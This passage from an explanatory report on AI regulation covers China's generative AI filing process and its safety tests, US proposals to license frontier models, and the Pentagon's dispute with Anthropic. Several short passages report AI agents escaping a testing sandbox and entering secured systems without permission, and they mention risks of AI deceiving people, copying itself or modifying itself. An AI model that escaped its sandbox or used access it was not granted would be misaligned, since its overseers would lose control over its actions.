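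Companies that build on someone else's filed model have a lighter duty, called registration, which local offices handle. The table follows Mondaq's guide except for the last row, which is an inference from Article 2.

| What the company does | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Offers its own model to the public in mainland China | National filing |
| Builds an app that calls a filed model through an API | Local registration |
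| Puts an unfiled open model on its own servers and offers it to the public | National filing |
| Retrains a filed model so heavily that it becomes a separate model | Probably national filing; no rule says how much retraining is too much |
| Lets only its own employees use a model | Neither |
| Publishes a model's weights but runs no service | Probably neither |

### From self-assessment to the public list

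The company first tests its own model. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document, TC260-003, that told providers how to do this and to submit the resulting report with their filing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard based on TC260-003, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes it as the de facto benchmark for registering large models. The organisations that drafted it included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, which are among the companies that take the tests.

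The company then applies through the cyberspace office in its province or city, according to the regulator's notice in TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Officials there check the documents and usually question the model themselves through a test account. If satisfied, they pass the file to the CAC in Beijing, which can test the model again. The Measures require the company to explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help. But neither the Measures nor the standard describes the officials' own tests, so a company can pass every published test and still not know whether its filing will be accepted.

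A successful service receives a filing number and appears on a public list. Once an app is live, it must display the model's name and filing number.

The Measures set no deadline for the officials' decision. Companies generally allow several months, but the public notices list only completed filings and do not show how long each took or how many failed. Apple's phone assistant, Apple Intelligence, completed its filing on 8 July 2026 under a number containing the digits 20250616, according to IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026). If those digits are the date Apple applied, it waited almost 13 months. Apple is not a typical applicant, because it is a foreign company and its service runs partly on the phone. The filing covered only iPhones, and Apple completed another step for iPads and laptops in November, Yicai reported.

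### What the company has to test

The 2025 standard sets pass marks for both the training data and the finished model, according to CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People check the training data | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
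| Software checks the training data | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model answers questions likely to draw out harmful content | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| The model faces questions that it should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| The model faces questions that it should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

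The company writes the question banks itself and must update them at least once a month. It must also check each source of training data, such as a website, and drop any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are breaches of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, including their privacy and health. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for services such as medical advice.

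The final test in the table prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse anything political. The test's questions must cover China's political system, history, beliefs and national heroes, and the model has to discuss these subjects without making forbidden statements.

### The small place of catastrophic risks

None of the 31 risks is about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. Some dangerous answers could still count as terrorism, a threat to national security or "other content prohibited by laws", so a company might include a few questions about explosives or viruses, but these would have little effect on the score. The standard requires at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 on each of the first 17 risks and 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130, and the company chooses the other questions. If 20 of 2,000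 questions asked for help with biological weapons and the model gave full instructions every time, those answers would be 1% of the total, and the model would pass if it did well on the rest.

The 2024 document advised companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for models that could write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. It included no test or pass mark for these dangers, and the 2025 standard's requirements do not include the advice.

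Other Chinese rules have begun to address wider risks, but mostly outside the filing process. The revised Cybersecurity Law directs the state to strengthen AI risk monitoring and assessment, as *Boiling the Frog* (2026) notes. Guidance from September 2025 helps officials respond after launch by asking providers to report certain serious incidents immediately, such as those affecting more than 10,000 users, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. *Boiling the Frog* also describes a planned mandatory standard for AI agents. But in October 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concluded that China's rules did not yet cover agents at all, although they covered AI output more completely than any other country's.

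China therefore has a pre-release power, but officials mainly use it to control the content a model produces. A model that broke out of a sandbox as OpenAI's agents did could pass all five tests in the table.

### How many services have filed

| Date | National filings | Local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

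Companies completed 446 national filings in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and another 497 in the first ten months of 2026. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these figures count services, so they do not show how many models or companies are involved.

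In September and October the CAC completed more than two filings a day. Local offices share the work, but at that pace experts can test few services for as long as Fable 5 was tested. The number is high partly because there is no compute threshold. Officials review a phone maker's photo assistant under the same article as a frontier model, which leaves them less time for the few models that could do great harm.

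### Updates and published weights

A filing covers a service, which can outlast several models. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* found only two entries for DeepSeek in the algorithm register. The first appeared in June 2024, seven months before the launch that made the company famous. The 2025 standard requires companies to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, but does not require them to wait for officials to approve the result.

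According to Mondaq's guide, a major change to a service's features or underlying model may require an amended filing. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 records only one amendment, although more than 1,100 services were already on the list and Chinese developers were releasing new models every few weeks. Some developers may have made new filings instead, but the figure still suggests that officials examine a service closely when it first appears and seldom stop its later versions.

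The Measures leave a larger gap for models with published weights. They regulate services, and a developer that only uploads weights for others to download has arguably not provided one. The duty falls instead on any company that runs the model for the public in mainland China. According to *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), the rules did not seem to target open-source models specifically.

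Article 17 does not clearly let officials stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, though they could try to do so informally or under another law. Several of China's leading developers publish their weights, so Chinese frontier models commonly reach users this way. Suppose a developer in Hangzhou publishes a model's weights and files its chatbot on 1 March, and in May officials discover a serious danger and refuse the filing. The developer cannot lawfully open the chatbot to the mainland public, but people all over the world have already had the model for two months.

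### What happens to companies that do not file

Under Article 21 of the Measures, officials first apply the penalties in other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can warn a company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the fault by a deadline. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Article 20 allows the CAC to have other authorities block foreign services by technical means.

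Officials enforce the filing duty largely through national campaigns. A 2025 campaign against AI misuse began with unfiled models, among other targets. By June 2025, officials in Shanghai had made platforms take more than 2,700 AI agents offline for breaking the rules. Another national campaign, which began in April 2026, prioritized missing filings and registrations. Its first phase dealt with over 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Mondaq's guide.

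Both campaigns also covered illegal content and other violations, so neither figure shows how many products officials removed only because nobody had filed them. Most of the 14,000 must have been small products, because China has only a handful of frontier developers. The guide describes a company that added a chatbot to its app through a filed model's API and assumed the model developer's filing was enough. Local officials disagreed and told it to complete its own procedure. The company had already launched, so in this case officials enforced the pre-launch requirement only after release.

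A large developer has more to lose from skipping the filing because it cannot hide a chatbot with millions of users and depends on the same regulator for its other internet services. Phone makers also link the filing to their hardware. In September, Apple added its AI filing numbers to the official approval records of its recent iPhones.

### A licence or a registration?

Chinese law calls the procedure *bei'an*, meaning "putting on record". Under Article 23 of the Measures, providers must obtain a permit where other laws require one, which implies that the filing itself is not a permit. The formal reason for this wording is that China's Administrative Licensing Law does not allow ministries to create new licences through their own rules, such as the Interim Measures. Mondaq's guide likewise calls filing a procedural duty and warns that a filing number does not certify that a product is lawful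 in every respect.

Outside researchers often describe the process as closer to a licence. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) interprets Article 17 as requiring developers to register their models and pass a security assessment before deployment. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024) says that Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, opened fully to the public in 2023 after a filing application and government approval.

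The researchers' description fits the practice better than the legal term "filing". In an ordinary registration, a company submits its details and carries on, but a Chinese developer cannot safely launch its chatbot while its filing is pending, even if officials take a year to answer. For a first public launch in mainland China, the filing has the same effect as the licences that Western legislators have debated but not adopted for frontier models. For later versions, it is weaker than a full licence, and it does not cover training, internal use or, probably, the publication of weights.

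An agency that refuses a licence under the Administrative Licensing Law must give written reasons and tell the applicant how to appeal or sue. But the CAC treats its procedure as a filing, so it can leave an application unanswered without issuing a formal refusal that the developer could challenge in court.

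## Proposals to license frontier models and why none became law

Neither the United States nor the EU requires frontier developers to get official approval before a public launch, though China in effect does. Members of Congress have proposed a licence, or something close to one, several times since 2023, but no proposal has reached a floor vote. State legislators got further in California and New York, where they passed bills that would have forbidden developers to release a model posing an unreasonable risk of disaster. California's governor vetoed the first bill, and New York's governor signed the second only after legislators agreed to drop the prohibition.

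### How licences work in other industries

A company that needs a licence cannot go ahead until an official decides that it meets a standard. A duty to test a product before release is weaker, because a company that has run the test may be free to release the product whatever the result.

In the US, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds that clinical trials show it to be safe and effective. From 1938 to 1962, an application to sell a drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding its application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in other countries. In 1962 Congress required the FDA to explicitly approve a new drug before it could be sold.

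The Federal Aviation Administration must approve each new aircraft design. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to certify parts of the work. It approved Boeing's 737 MAX this way. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional inquiry found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency.

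The builder of a nuclear power station has traditionally needed a permit to build it and a licence to run it. An AI law that followed this pattern would require permission before a large training run and again before anyone used the finished model.

### Proposals in Congress from 2023 to 2025

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework that September. Under it, an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, on condition that they tested their models before deployment, managed the risks and reported incidents. The framework was a short outline without bill text,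 and did not specify how long the body could take to decide or what a model had to do to pass.

Markus Anderljung and more than 20 co-authors, some of them employees of AI companies, had examined the case for regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation* that July. They named three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and a model can spread quickly if someone publishes or steals it. They wanted governments to have experts write safety standards, require developers to register and report, and empower a regulator to enforce the standards. The strictest form of enforcement they discussed was a licence, which a regulator could require for deployment or for development. They accepted that licensing could slow innovation and favour established companies.

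The proposal shows why it is hard to start with a licence. Several states now have reporting laws, but no American authority has written a safety standard precise enough for a frontier model to pass or fail.

Senators from both parties returned to the idea in December 2024 with a bill to create a review office in the Commerce Department. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024) would have covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, were accessible to users in the United States, and were either general-purpose or designed for subjects such as biology, nuclear development or hacking.

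Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. Under the text on Congress.wiki, the Department of Energy would run an evaluation programme, and nobody could deploy an advanced AI system without meeting the programme's requirements, such as handing over details of the system's training and design. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. A developer that met these requirements could apparently release a model even if it had tested badly. A 2026 draft from Sen. Blackburn's office contains a similar programme with an "obligation to participate".

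Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

### Two state bills that forbade dangerous releases

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft of the weights and the ability to shut down every copy it controlled. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

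The bill did not require a licence. The developer would have judged whether the risk was unreasonable, and the state attorney general could have sued if he disagreed. In August 2024, legislators amended the bill to remove a proposed state agency for frontier models and to limit the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. He could still have asked a judge to stop a release if he learned of the danger in time.

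OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic, which had suggested some of the August amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in June 2025. The first version of the RAISE Act barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The March 2026 amendment dropped the prohibition and replaced much of the text with California's reporting rules.

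### The federal bills of 2026

The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 prompted a new round of bills in Congress. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, concerns emergency shutdowns. Others would let officials examine or block a model before its release.

The American AI Security Act comes closest to a licence. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November, according to MeriTalk. Before releasing or substantially modifying a covered model, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

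Suppose a developer submits a model on 1 March. If the NSA finishes its review by 31 March and recommends stronger safeguards, the developer generally has to add them before release. If the agency extends the review and still hasn't finished by 30 April, the developer can release the model. The bill resembles the drug law of 1938, which allowed a drug to be sold if the government didn't object in time. This protects developers from the open-ended wait that companies face in China, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline.

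Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and news accounts of it conflict. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as a bill about audits and transparency reports. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) adds incident reporting and risk assessments but mentions no power to stop a model. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development.

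Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the secretary suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power would therefore cover training and models that a developer uses only in-house. But developers would not have to ask permission, so a release would remain lawful unless the secretary acted.

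The secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, without hearing the developer first if the danger was too urgent to wait. The order would take effect on delivery and last up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have another 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on current facts. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

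Under this timetable, an order served on 1 March could keep a model off the market, and no court could examine the evidence until mid-April. During that time, judges could hear claims that the law itself was unconstitutional, but they could review the secretary's reasons only after a final order. An order as short as the 18-day one against Anthropic would end before ordinary court review began.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A developer would argue that "imminent" must require more than that, and a court might agree. This ambiguity matters more than the time limits because, on the literal reading, the secretary could suspend almost any model with dangerous abilities and poor safeguards.

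The bill is clearer about how the secretary would learn of such a risk. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed private evaluator, which would refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers would also have to report any loss of control over a model, even if it harmed no one. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, interprets this as covering any model that escapes its testing sandbox, but points out that the government could act only on much larger dangers.

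Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would make it harder, but perhaps not impossible, to repeat the June order against Anthropic. The Commerce Department had cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and it could argue that this was a different ground from imminent catastrophic risk.

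In September, the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They were discussing a duty of care, which would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* says the negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report, adds that the commerce secretary could have sent government auditors to test products. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

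Anthropic drafted its own bill, which would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. In a letter to Newsom on 15 October, the company proposed that the government "should be able to ask a court to block" a model after a review found a serious risk, CNA reported. This would put the burden on officials to persuade a judge before the release. Under the Senate draft, as reported in September, the company might have to sue after officials had already refused.

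Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public. The law firm says the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured computer systems without permission. OpenAI's agents got into such systems without permission in July, so the scope of the ban would depend heavily on whether a model had to meet all the criteria or only some.

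| Proposal | Who could stop a release | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, by making recommendations | The developer can release after the review period |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | The developer can release at any time |
| Senate draft | The government, with a challenge in federal court | Not settled |
| Anthropic's October letter | A court, at the government's request | The developer can release |
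| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The ban itself applies to superintelligence | Release stays illegal |

### Scarce expertise and capture by incumbents

Officials who license frontier models need to be able to judge them, and most people with that skill work for the developers. A government could hire more testers and charge developers for the cost, as the FDA does with drug companies. It could also license private evaluators, as the FRONTIER Act would. Gottheimer objects that such organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The 737 MAX also shows the risk of delegating certification, although in that case the certifiers were Boeing's own employees. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to show that they were independent of the AI industry.

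The lack of an agreed test is a harder problem than the shortage of staff. Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance of an attack that kills a million people at 1 in 10,000, and another at 1 in a million. The expected number of deaths is then 100 by the first estimate and one by the second, and there is no clinical trial to settle which is right. Even long testing can miss a serious fault, as it did with Fable 5.

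A licence could depend on things that officials can check more easily, such as whether the developer protects its model's weights, has an outside team attack its safeguards and can withdraw the model quickly. Such a licence would be useful, but it would not prove that the model was safe.

Critics also fear that large companies would use licensing to keep out competitors that could not afford lawyers and evaluators. Altman's call for licensing in 2023 made them more suspicious. Supporters usually respond by proposing to exempt smaller companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed evaluator. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so a cheap model with dangerous abilities could remain outside the law.

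The companies' conduct only partly supports the capture argument. If big developers expected a licence to protect them, they should have welcomed strict rules, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic's draft bill fits the argument better, since a developer would be helping to write the rules for its own industry. But the draft also includes a power to block Anthropic's own models. After the June order, a law with a known standard and a role for a judge could be useful to the company even if it never kept out a competitor.

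### Open models and competition with China

A licence would be hardest on developers who publish their weights. If regulators required these developers to be able to shut down every copy, or to keep users from removing the safeguards, the rule would in effect ban open models above the threshold. University researchers and small companies rely on open models because they can study and adapt them without the developer's permission.

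But a review before release is also most useful when a model's weights will be published, because publication can't be undone. SB 1047 partly addressed the difficulty by requiring shutdown only for copies that the developer controlled. The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to modified versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates, and people who knew of the order and were acting together with them. Someone unconnected to the developer who had downloaded the weights could probably keep using them.

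An American licence would also do little to stop a Chinese developer from publishing the weights of a dangerous model, and China's own filing requirement probably wouldn't stop it either. Opponents conclude that licensing would slow only American companies. WLRN quotes President Trump mocking the industry's calls for rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

The harm from a delay depends on what the law stops. The American AI Security Act would hold back release for at most 60 days if the developer accepted the NSA's recommendations, and the developer's engineers could meanwhile work on the next model. The delay would hurt the developer commercially but would harm national capability much less, because the government would already have the model and the developer could keep using it. A licence for training, or the pause that Sanders and Casar want, could slow American research,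 so the argument about China is a much stronger objection to those proposals.

### Free speech and prior restraint

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, government action that stops speech before it happens. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required a censorship board's approval before a cinema could show a film. Under the ruling, a board could review films in advance only if it quickly approved each film or went to court to stop the showing. The board had to prove its case there, and the court had to rule promptly.

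Those rules apply to AI only if releasing a model is a form of speech. In 1999, a federal appeals court panel held that an encryption program's source code was speech and that requiring a government licence to export it was unlawful. The court later withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules before the rehearing. It is harder to argue that model weights are speech, because people cannot read them as they can read source code. The government could also argue that a law against releasing a dangerous model regulates what the model does rather than any message.

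Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Anthropic's October letter does best by the standard of the film case, because the government would have to go to court. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the secretary at the hearing but delays ordinary court review for weeks. The American AI Security Act's clear deadline helps, but whether the act is lawful might depend on how soon a developer could challenge the NSA's recommendations before a judge.

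The First Amendment is therefore a reason to design a licence with short deadlines and early court review, though not yet a reason to think that every licence would fail.

### Whether states could go further

The Obernolte-Trahan proposal began as a 269-page draft in June 2026. Its most disputed part would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models. CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* explains that the ban would have covered state laws requiring tests before release. Technology companies prefer one national standard to 50 state standards, and they have a fair point, since a developer cannot easily train one model for Texas and another for Illinois.

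However, Congress could block state AI laws without passing an equally strong federal law. Public Citizen, a consumer group, said that the draft would leave oversight to a federal government that had "repeatedly failed to pass meaningful AI protections". The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a 10-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to pass a ban through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

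The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause would override new state duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, according to its sponsors' summary. The summary does not mention state licences, so a state law requiring official approval before release might survive, though developers would surely challenge it.

### Why the proposals failed

Newsom wrote in his veto message that SB 1047 selected models by size and cost, so it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. Both criticisms have some merit, but a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold and also applies regardless of setting.

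He may have thought a crude threshold acceptable in a law that mostly requires developers to publish and report. Still, the two bills differed mainly in what developers had to do, as SB 53 has no general ban on unreasonably risky releases and no shutdown requirement. New York's governor gave a different reason, wanting a common standard with California, but the Act lost its ban too. Both legislatures had accepted a rule against dangerous releases, and both governors kept it from becoming law after strong opposition from the industry. This doesn't prove that lobbying decided either case, since the governors may have sincerely feared losing AI companies to other states.

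The bills in Congress stalled long before a vote on licensing could test the arguments about expertise, speech and China. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors of the June draft split it into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. None had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" but still hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December.

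The Senate bill also stalled. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week. Days later, Trump said existing law gave the government adequate tools. Congress left for its pre-election break, and by 28 October the negotiators had made no further progress.

Democrats won both houses in the November midterms, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. States could then still require a licence, but she could lose Republican votes.

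All these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every Democrat votes to override. By 19 November, seven House Republicans had joined a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety, according to Smalley (2026), *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*.

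## Government purchasing as leverage

Congress has not passed a licensing law, but federal agencies can still set conditions on the models they buy. If a developer refuses the terms, the agency can buy from another. The Pentagon went much further in early 2026. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose, so Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and told all defence contractors to stop doing business with it.

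### How a buyer sets terms

An agency can set conditions in a contract, such as requiring the developer to report faults or let officials test each new version. The developer has its own conditions, usually in a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with the model, and there is no sale if the two sides can't agree.

A developer must also qualify as a supplier. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, keeps schedules of products on pre-negotiated terms that agencies can order without a full competition. Cloud software needs a security authorisation, and classified work needs a clearance. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new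 Claude model before the military uses it.

The harshest step is to exclude a supplier altogether. In an ordinary debarment, the agency first notifies the company and hears its response. Once the company is debarred, other contractors generally cannot give it a subcontract worth more than $45,000, except for off-the-shelf commercial products. Two supply-chain laws let the Pentagon exclude a company without the ordinary debarment process, and Hegseth used both.

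### Federal rules on how a purchased model behaves

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model must be truthful when users ask for facts, and must be a neutral tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. If an agency ends a contract because the developer broke these terms and did not fix the problem, the developer pays for removing the model. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

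In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, issued guidance telling agencies to put the two principles into their contracts and to obtain basic documents from developers, including the usage policy and a summary of how the model works. There is no agreed test of neutrality, so an official who dislikes a model's answers has some discretion to call them biased. But a developer can meet much of the second principle by disclosing the instructions it gives the model. Like the tests in China's filing process, these rules cover a model's answers but not dangerous abilities such as hacking.

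The 2026 rules on permitted uses are more demanding. On 9 January Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. A developer that accepts it cannot forbid any use that the law allows. In March the GSA proposed similar wording for its own schedules.

According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June sets further conditions. National security agencies must ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum also directs them to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

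### The two uses that Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military users was already looser than its commercial policy. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human making the decision.

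That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

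When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he called these concerns understandable but said that no supplier could have a veto over the military and that other suppliers had never raised such objections. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, later said that Anthropic had suggested officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A commander could hardly accept that arrangement during an operation.

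The Pentagon has the better argument on who should decide military policy, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. That argument is weaker for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic was also making a technical claim about its own product. A manufacturer that thinks its engine will fail at high altitude has good reason not to sell it for high-altitude flight. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

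Anthropic could not have enforced the restrictions by technical means. It cannot see what the military asks Claude, so it might never have known if the Pentagon had broken the terms, and it cannot shut down a model that it has already delivered.

### From the ultimatum to the ban

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

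At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Several agencies cut off access within hours. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon soon afterwards.

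Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The government's case rested on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and complained that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press. Yet on 4 March he emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

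The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. It argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the second law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
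| Origin | Defence legislation | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
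| Result | California court ruled for Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the presidential directive, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacking, and that openly insisting on contract terms is neither. The law also requires the Secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. Lin found only boilerplate statements that no such measures were available. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

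Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She did not order anyone to buy Claude, and the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

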